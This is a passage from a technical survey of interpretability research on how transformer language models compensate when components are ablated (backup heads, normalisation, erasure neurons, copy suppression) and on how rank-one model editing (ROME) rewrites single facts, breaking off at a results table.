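where $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any shift that all logits share, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The weights $p_i$ keep tokens that the model would almost never choose from dominating the result. The method needs two runs per candidate plus two shared ones, and the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answers.

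Gong and colleagues tested the score on the name-mover circuit, with the three name-movers as $S$ and the remaining 141 heads as candidates. They used AUC to measure how well the score picked out the eight known backups. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
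|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best score from the intact model, based on gradients | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong three heads as $S$ | 0.40 |

The last row is a control that tests whether any equally severe damage would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. With these sets as $S$, the ranking was worse than guessing. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method that simply favoured late heads would also score well. To control for this, the ranking was also scored among heads in those layers alone, and the AUC was still 0.909. Mean ablation and resampling gave slightly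 better results than zero ablation.

The backups are easier to find than the comparison with intact-model scores suggests. The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup and scores that examine each head separately, but the real backups already contributed 0.57 to the margin before any ablation. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name-movers gave an AUC of 0.93 without ablation. The backups also responded gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name-movers' output in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4% at each step. This is compatible with the argument of Ahmad and colleagues that ablation only reveals a relationship that already exists between components. They found such a relationship in seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit.

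Only four of the eight known backup heads were among the method's top eight. Errors in the labels may partly explain this. At least one of the eight known backups is in layer 9, the same layer as two of the name-movers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so that head's output can't change in response to the loss of the name-movers.

In another test, which does not rely on the labels, Gong and colleagues ablated the name-movers and then froze eight other heads at their original outputs, so that these could not compensate. Freezing the known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The eight heads that ranked highest on the best intact-model score included none of the known backups, yet freezing them lowered the margin by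 1.36. Heads outside the original list of backups therefore account for much of the compensation.

Evidence from other circuits is weaker, partly because nobody has labelled their backups. Across twelve tests in GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head, the scores from conditional co-ablation had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair each head carried. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four main heads for continuing repeated sequences, then ten more heads chosen by each method. Removing the ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. But in three models, removing the ten heads with the largest effects in ordinary single ablations did even more damage. Heads chosen by the intact-model score that had performed best in the name-mover test also did slightly more damage on average than those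 chosen by conditional co-ablation.

### Relearning after removal

Self-repair happens while the weights stay fixed. A model that has had a part permanently removed can also recover through further training, which changes the remaining weights. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using small models they had trained to label names in text. They ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained the models on the same task.

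Pruning DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, reduced its F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. Place names were then represented more strongly in earlier layers than before pruning. Many of the neurons that came to represent them had previously responded to words with similar meanings, and they kept some of that role.

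The recovery shows that the rest of the network could quickly relearn the task. It doesn't show that any knowledge of place names survived the pruning, because the retraining data contained labelled place names. The method of choosing neurons is also open to doubt. In DistilGPT2, another small model, pruning the same number of neurons at random hurt performance more than pruning the supposed place-name neurons. The randomly pruned model recovered more slowly, but it too had regained its original score after eight passes.

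Recovery after training on unrelated data is better evidence that something survived the removal. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports such recovery in networks where each concept is a logical clause that researchers can look for in the weights. After they erased one clause, further training on different clauses could bring it back. During this training, the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, which suggests that the training mostly undid the erasure rather than rebuilding the concept elsewhere.

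## What causes the compensation

A network can make up for a missing component without containing a spare copy of it. Some of the recovery occurs because normalization steps rescale the remaining activations. Some comes from components that were lowering the logit the missing component raised, and that lower it less after the removal. Researchers have measured how much several of these mechanisms contribute, but in different models and on different tasks, so the shares can't be added up.

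### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size, which Rushing and Nanda call $S$ in the intact run and $S'$ after an ablation. If no later component responds to the ablation, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. With the old factor, the logit would have become $\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}$. The new factor multiplies that by $S/S'$, and subtracting the original logit gives the formula.

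Suppose the logit is 15 before the ablation, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

Ablation tends to shrink the residual stream because components that favour the same token write in similar directions. Removing one shortens their sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been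 helping.

None of this restores the information that the head supplied. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same number, so it widens the existing gaps between them. A ratio of 1.02 increases the correct token's lead over a rival from 10 logits to 10.2, but it also puts the correct token further behind any rival it already trails.

To estimate how much normalisation matters, Rushing and Nanda divided the repair it caused on each token by the head's direct effect on that token, clipped the result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged. The average was around 30% in many layers of several models, which they treat as a rough indication. Without clipping, tokens with tiny direct effects produced absurd values, and they concede that the figure may partly reflect normalisation outweighing the direct effect in 30% of cases. The figure is also a fraction of the head's direct effect, although the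 paper sometimes describes it as a fraction of all self-repair.

### Neurons that cancel earlier output

Suppose a head adds $x$ to the logit of the correct token, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. Together they contribute $0.3x$. Zeroing the head removes the input the neuron was responding to, so the neuron stops subtracting and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The head's direct effect was $x$, so the remaining $0.7x$ counts as self-repair.

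Rushing and Nanda call such neurons erasure neurons. McGrath and colleagues, who had seen the same behaviour in whole MLP layers, describe an extreme case in which a network outputs $x + f$ and $f$ always equals $-x$. The output is always 0, so ablating $x$ has no effect, even though nothing has replaced $x$.

"Repair" is a questionable word for this. In the intact model, the head and the neuron together contributed $0.3x$, and the ablation removes that amount. The total effect correctly measures what the model loses, while the direct effect is misleading because it leaves out a cancellation that happens on every run.

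To find erasure neurons, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most. On each of these, they picked the neuron that compensated most. That neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, although the layer as a whole nearly always raised it. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested.

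The neurons involved differ from one prompt to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer shift slightly after an ablation, but they shift in both directions and much of the change cancels out. They give no overall share for erasure neurons because small changes to the experiment could easily have changed it.

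### Copy suppression

Attention heads can cancel earlier output too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, or L10H7. It is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had found working against the correct name in sentences about Mary and John. McDougall and colleagues describe its behaviour in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
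2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

To test whether copy suppression was the attention head's main function, researchers removed everything else the head does and measured how closely the model's predictions on web text matched its original ones. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect.

In the sentences about Mary and John, the name-mover heads copy "Mary" into the prediction, so L10H7 suppresses "Mary". When the name-movers are ablated, L10H7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated them and calculated how much each later head contributed to the recovery. L10H7 and the other opposing head, L11H10, together accounted for 39% of it. This helps to explain why heads outside the list of known backups compensated for so much of the loss when Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation.

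When the name-movers predict a name, the two suppressing heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Once the name-movers are removed, the suppressing heads therefore attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less, while the backups attend to it more and raise its logit.

McDougall and colleagues also tested which part of the name-movers' output matters to the later heads. They removed the part that points directly towards the prediction "Mary" from what the backup heads received, and this made little difference to most of them. Those heads must therefore respond to something else in that output, which the researchers did not identify.

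### Redistribution of attention

Attention heads also have a normalisation step. A head scores each position in the text, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so removing one position's score increases the weights of the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make an important score look irrelevant.

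In their example, two positions carry the same information. The three positions have values of 1, 1 and 0, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

| Scores ablated | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Methods based on gradients fail here as well. If $a_j$ is the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight and $g_j$ the effect of that weight on the model's output $z$, then

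$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

For the first position, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Raising its score would move weight to it from a position that is just as useful.

Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights in real models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output. Every input contained some, averaging 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts mean little, because they chose the cut-offs only to get a manageable set of examples. In the cases they plotted, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than expected from ablating each separately.

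Edin and colleagues don't estimate how much self-repair this causes. The usual measure would miss much of it because it covers only direct effects. If a later head switches its attention to another position and its output stays the same, the earlier component that produced the score looks unimportant, but the measure shows no self-repair.

### Compensation as a fixed response

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, one with the component and one without it. That is too little to show how a later component responds. Suppose that a later component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the main component is gone. The invented figures below show two ways to get from one to the other:

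| Main component's remaining output | Gradual response | Response with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

Ahmad and colleagues measured the steps in between. They conclude that the response is gradual because each later component has a fixed sensitivity to the main one, and that this sensitivity already affects the intact model.

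The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, each with seven to nine billion weights) whether short factual statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. For example, a sentence placing the Space Needle in Seattle might be paired with one placing it in Paris. In each model, much of the answer depended on one or two neurons. Giving these core neurons the values they had on the partner statement reduced the model's margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

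To compare different interventions, Ahmad and colleagues place them all on one scale. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner and $v$ the value that the experimenter imposes. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, so it carries no information about which is true. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement.

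Zero ablation can correspond to almost any dose on this scale. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. For the false statement, $\Delta$ is +4 and the dose is +2. In both cases, zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" rather than removing the neuron's information.

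Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 when the reference set is balanced, but the dose for individual pairs was as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements is about equally likely to leave the neuron roughly unchanged or to give it roughly the opposite value. The size of the disturbance also affects interactions with other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the measured effect of replacing an activation includes these interactions, which scale with the distance between the old value and the new one.

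Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how later units responded at each dose. A unit here is a neuron or a fixed direction in the output of a head or MLP layer. To find unit $r$'s contribution, they swapped its activation for the one it had on the partner statement, with the core neurons still held at the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Their law is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

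where $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information, and $\gamma_r$ is its sensitivity to the core. They call a unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma_r$ a relay, since a relay passes the core's signal on. For one Mistral neuron, $\text{own}_r$ was −0.393 and $\gamma_r$ was −0.398, which gives:

| Dose | State of the core neurons | Neuron's contribution to the margin |
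|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.79 |
| 0 | Uninformative | −0.39 |
| −1 | Values from the partner statement | about 0 |

With an ablation dose of 0, this neuron would count as contributing 0.40 of self-repair. It still lowers the margin after the ablation, but by less than before.

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. A nonzero slope doesn't show that a unit's response is linear, so the researchers fitted lines to the doses +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict new measurements at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variation, and the typical error was 9% of a unit's range.

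These results are strong evidence against a sharp switch in most of the units. They are weaker evidence for a straight line, because a slightly curved fit and joining the neighbouring measured points both predicted the same measurements better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a smooth, roughly linear response but have not ruled out other smooth shapes.

If the sensitivity is fixed, it should be visible in the weights without running the model. The researchers compared the direction each core neuron writes to the stream with the directions each later unit reads. Units better aligned with the core tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. Alignment gives only a ranking and doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as well with a unit's ordinary contribution in the intact model as with its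 slope, so it may reflect how strongly the unit is involved in the task generally. The response was already present in the base models, so it came from pretraining and not from instruction tuning.

Ahmad and colleagues picked units whose output promotes or suppresses readable words such as "true" or "wrong", so the ratio of three counterweights to every relay may not be typical. The study also doesn't show what share of all compensation these units provide. Their importance varied widely. With the core neurons at a dose of −1, one Gemma neuron supplied between 22% and 31% of the remaining margin, while one Llama neuron supplied less than 2%.

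The main experiments also cover only one task, judged at a single token. The linear law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, the range between the neuron's natural values on the two statements. Most responses level off beyond −1. Zero ablation, the simplest kind, often falls outside this range, so the law may not predict its result.

### Two figures for normalisation

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one, and they report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response they examined. This does not contradict the earlier 30%, because the two percentages measure different things.

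Normalisation repairs a logit mostly by enlarging everything that remains in the stream. Rushing and Nanda's figure includes that enlargement, whereas Ahmad and colleagues ask how much one unit's own contribution changes. When $S/S'$ is 1.02, a logit of 15 rises by 0.30, but a neuron contributing −0.79 becomes only 0.016 more negative, which doesn't count as repair. Normalisation could therefore have a large effect on the logit while barely changing the neuron's contribution in the same run. It also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, yet many of the counterweights changed sign in this way at strong enough doses.

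The interventions differ as well. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the stream. Replacing a neuron's value with the one from an opposite statement adds a new signal, and a large enough swap lengthens the stream. At a dose of −1, the equivalent of $S/S'$ ranged from 0.99 to 1.08 in the three models checked. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation is a cause of repair when researchers delete components, and that their own check doesn't apply to deletion. The 4.5% is also the highest value among three example neurons, one per model, each measured on 50 pairs of statements.

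Differences in method therefore seem enough to explain the gap, although nobody has computed both figures for the same ablation. In any case, the claim of a single explanation is too strong, because a fixed sensitivity in later neurons can't account for the repair of last-layer heads in Pythia-160M, which have no neurons after them.

### Dormant backups and active opponents

Ahmad and colleagues reject the usual picture of a backup as a component that stays inactive until the main one fails. They tested their alternative on the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small by varying the dose on two name-movers and measuring ten later heads. L10H7, the copy-suppressing head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Five of the seven known backup heads they could test also had small but reliable negative slopes.

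So the largest response in this circuit comes from a head that was plainly active beforehand. The backups are harder to classify, because a negative slope means only that a component contributes more as the core's signal fades, not that it works against the right answer in the intact model. In Mistral, one neuron that the study counts as a counterweight had an $\text{own}_r$ of 0.095 and a $\gamma_r$ of −0.093. By its fitted line, it contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 when the core carries no information, so "dormant backup" describes it at least as well as "counterweight" does.

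The toy network that Gong and colleagues used to define a dormant backup leads to the same conclusion. The backup contributes $(1-q)b$, with $b$ equal to 1. If the main heads weaken gradually, so that $q$ falls from 1 to 0, the backup's contribution rises linearly from 0 to 1. A component that contributes nothing in the intact network can therefore still follow the law.

The law does exclude a backup that works like a switch. McGrath and colleagues' toy function behaves this way, because it returns the whole input as soon as $x$ differs from it. With an input of 5, lowering $x$ to 4 makes the network output 4 + 5 = 9. A real backup like this would badly overcompensate for slight damage. Gong and colleagues' stepwise test suggests that the backups in the name-mover circuit respond gradually. Ahmad and colleagues agree that a component with almost no sensitivity in the intact model, which became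 active only under ablation, would contradict their account, and they say their results don't rule out such components elsewhere.

Differences in dose may also explain why self-repair looks erratic on ordinary text. If every resampled value is a different dose, the same head will seem well repaired on one token and badly repaired on the next, even when the later components follow a simple rule. Testing this would require a definition of dose for ordinary text, and it isn't obvious how to define it without a matching "opposite" prompt.

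### Robustness that training did not ask for

It is surprising that models trained without dropout can withstand ablation, since none of their components are ablated during training. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component by accident, so that networks able to cope with the damage do better. They present this "natural dropout" as a conjecture and mention superposition as another possible cause, but they have no direct evidence for either.

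Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, which treats the residual stream as a running guess at the next token. Each layer updates the guess to reduce its error. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same task, such as moving a name. The earliest one does it and leaves a signal that the task is complete, so later heads don't repeat it. If an experimenter ablates the early head, the signal never appears and a later head does the task instead.

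Some evidence fits this picture. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) found that the prediction error in the residual stream falls from layer to layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust. If each layer were a specialised step that relied on the exact output of the one before, accuracy should have fallen further. But deleting a layer can also be harmless because the layer was doing little for that prediction, so these figures don't measure compensation.

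Rushing and Nanda looked for the "task complete" signal more directly. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the reduction grew with the amount they added. Other heads contributed more. In another test, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, and the backups began to act as name-movers, so both groups seem to respond to the same cue.

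The hypothesis also has clear exceptions, including the basic heads that the network doesn't seem to compensate for. Some circuits depend on heads acting in a particular order, which leaves little room for a later head to compensate. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as support for iterative inference, but this is circular if iterative inference is also used to explain self-repair.

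The iterative inference hypothesis mainly concerns backups. It explains why a later head might do the missing task, but L10H7 doesn't do that task and only suppresses "Mary" less. Normalisation doesn't involve a task. Where backups do respond, the hypothesis is compatible with a fixed sensitivity, since a head could respond in proportion to the strength of the "task complete" signal.

Where the mechanism of compensation is known, robustness mostly looks like a by-product of something useful in the intact model. Normalisation rescales activations in every run, with or without an ablation. Copy suppression lowers GPT-2 small's overall prediction error by correcting naive copying. When McDougall and colleagues removed L10H7's direct effect, the model went from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They do not conclude that the head formed to improve calibration. It might have formed to curb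 early copying, with better calibration as a side effect. It might also offset GPT-2's built-in tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because the model uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. This can't fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also occurs in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

### Experiments that could settle it

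The most useful experiment would be a graded ablation on ordinary text, measuring the response of every later component and not just those with readable vocabulary. Small reductions in the main component matter most, because a later component with a fixed sensitivity should respond to them, while a true reserve should respond only to larger ones.

To control separately for normalisation, researchers can hold $S$ at its original value during the ablation and measure how much repair remains. They can also use models without normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) replaces the normalisation layers in every size of GPT-2 with linear operations, with little loss of performance. Any repair in those models would need another cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because removing the layers requires further training, which leaves systematic differences from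 the original models. Removing them also didn't improve attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of the effect of replacing a component. Other nonlinear steps, perhaps including the attention softmax, must therefore cause much of that method's error.

A stricter test of the fixed-sensitivity account would be to use the weights alone to rank the components of a new circuit by how strongly they should respond, then check which ones do. The ranking would have to include indirect routes, which a comparison of what one component writes with what another reads would miss. In GPT-2 small, L11H10's response to the name-movers was curved until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7, which had been passing on much of the signal. Indirect routes also seem to matter for the backup heads in Pythia-410M.

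Intermediate versions of a model, saved during training, could help show whether compensation is a by-product. McDougall and colleagues propose checking whether suppressing heads appear at the same time as the copying heads they counteract. If they do, that would support the idea that the suppressing heads formed to correct the copying heads.

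## How rank-one editing rewrites a single fact

Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME) partly to test a theory of how models store facts. If an MLP layer works as a key-value store, writing one new value under the right key should change one fact and little else. ROME's edits largely do this, although their success is weak evidence of where a model stores its facts.

### Tracing a fact through the network

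To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which needs three runs on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt and the experimenter saves every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. This removes most of the information about which building the prompt concerns.
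3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but puts one saved vector back, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation continues from there.

If $P$ is the probability of "Seattle", the noise has a total effect of $P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$, and the restored state has an indirect effect of $P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

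The stream at layer 15 contains the output of both attention and MLP layers, so the researchers also restored each kind separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring the output of a single layer did almost nothing. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. This suggests that the fact is stored across a broad band of MLP layers rather than in one layer.

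Another test restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while freezing the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept theirs. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn a representation of the subject into facts about it. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast.

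Some prompts did not follow the average pattern. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", and for one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi". In some other prompts, no group of MLP layers mattered much at the tokens of the subject's name. The general pattern held with several kinds of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough to damage the prediction.

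Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers supply facts about the subject, and that later attention layers copy those facts to the last token. They conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They tested this with ROME, which writes a fact into just one of those layers.

### Deriving the update

Let $W$ be the second matrix of the chosen MLP layer, the one that turns keys into values. Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimises the total squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

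$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

An editor wants a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat WK - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat Wk_* = v_*$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a vector of unknown multipliers, $\Lambda$, for the constraint:

$$L = \tfrac12\lVert \hat WK - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat Wk_* - v_*)$$

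Setting the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat WKK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Substituting this into the constraint determines the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

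The change to the matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. The row vector determines how strongly a given key triggers the edit, and the column vector determines what the edit adds to the output. Although the change has rank one, it generally alters every weight in the matrix.

The formula needs only $C$, which summarises how the model's keys are distributed, and not a full list of the keys, which nobody has. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys, recorded while the model processed randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. They used every token, not just the names of subjects. Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the update, so the number of keys doesn't affect the size of the edit.

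*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) derives the same update from a different objective, without assuming that $W$ is already the best fit. Among rank-one changes that make the layer return $v_*$ for $k_*$, this update adds the least variation to the layer's output on typical keys.

### Choosing the key and the value

The key has to represent the subject in many contexts. To find it for the Space Needle, the editor puts short random texts before the name, runs each through the model and records the neuron activity at the last token of the name. The key, $k_*$, is the average of these recordings. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score in the main test fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

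The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector at a middle layer will eventually produce "Paris". ROME finds one by gradient descent with the weights frozen. It replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

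Here $p$ is the prompt about the location, the $x_j$ are random texts placed before it, and $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place. The first term falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how much the edit changes the predictions for $p'$, the prompt "Space Needle is a". It is meant to keep the model predicting that the Space Needle is a tower while the predicted location changes.

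After at most 20 steps, $z$ becomes $v_*$ and the formula inserts it. Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the layers where their traces showed MLP effects. An edit took about two seconds on one GPU.

### How much of the change reaches other keys

For any other key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by

$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

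The first factor is the intended change, and the fraction is the share of it that the other key $k$ receives. For $k = k_*$ the share is 1, as the constraint requires. The edit leaves a key's output unchanged only if $k_*^\top C^{-1}k = 0$.

For example, the edited subject might have the key $k_* = (1, 0)$ and another subject the key $k = (0.6, 0.8)$. If keys are equally common in all directions, so that $C$ is the identity matrix $I$, the share is the dot product of the two keys, 0.6, and the other subject receives 60% of the change.

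If keys like $k$ are common in the sample, so that $C = I + 9kk^\top$, the share falls to about 9%. Because $k$ has length 1, $C^{-1} = I - 0.9\,kk^\top$. The numerator is then 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the denominator is 1 − 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.676, which gives a share of 0.06/0.676 ≈ 0.09.

A third subject, with the key $(0.6, -0.8)$, shows the cost of this protection:

| Key | Share with $C = I$ | Share when keys like $k$ are common |
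|---|---|---|
| Edited subject, (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Common key $k$, (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 9% |
| Rare key, (0.6, −0.8) | 60% | 111% |

The update protects the common key by tilting away from it and towards the rare one, which now receives more of the change than the edited subject does. The protection also works in only one direction, because if the editor rewrites the common key $k$ instead, 60% of the change (0.06/0.1) reaches $(1, 0)$.

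ROME therefore protects whatever is common in the sample used to estimate $C$. If the sample is ordinary Wikipedia text, this should mainly be general language processing and frequently mentioned subjects. An obscure subject whose key resembles the edited subject's gets little protection.

This part of the method does not protect other facts about the edited subject. The key represents the Space Needle rather than the question about it, so a prompt about its height or its architect also retrieves the new value. Only the choice of $v_*$ can preserve those facts, and the objective used to choose it checks for unwanted changes on just one general prompt about the subject.

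Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same fraction and measured it in eleven models, using the keys of 128 subjects. They interpret it as the overlap between two keys after whitening, a rescaling that shrinks the directions in which keys vary most and stretches the others. After whitening, two keys overlap strongly if they share something rare, but barely if they share only something common to most text. The fraction was close to zero for most pairs, but every layer of every model had some pairs that clearly overlapped. Within a model family, overlap was generally weaker in larger models.

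In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit there that made French the native language of one should do the same to the other. The names' shared endings probably explain this overlap more simply than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that the knowledge itself is closely related. Both surnames end in "ovsky", and "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, both end in "1". GPT-J's first MLP layer runs alongside the first attention layer, so it reads only the current token. Two names with the same last token would therefore have identical keys there, whatever their meaning. Keys in the middle layers, where ROME normally edits, include more context.

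The model can still answer correctly about another subject that receives a share of the change, because the formula describes the output of only one layer. The answer changes only if that share outweighs everything the other components contribute. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### How ROME compared with other editors

To test rank-one edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as one that places Liberty Island in Scotland. They edited one fact at a time and scored each edit in three ways. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures locality by checking whether other subjects that share the old answer keep it. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location,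 for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris.

The other methods change weights in different ways. Fine-tuning trains one MLP matrix on the new statement, and the constrained version limits how far each weight can move. KE and MEND use a second network, trained beforehand, to predict a suitable weight change. Knowledge Neurons looks for neurons associated with the fact and changes their output weights. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits:

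| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
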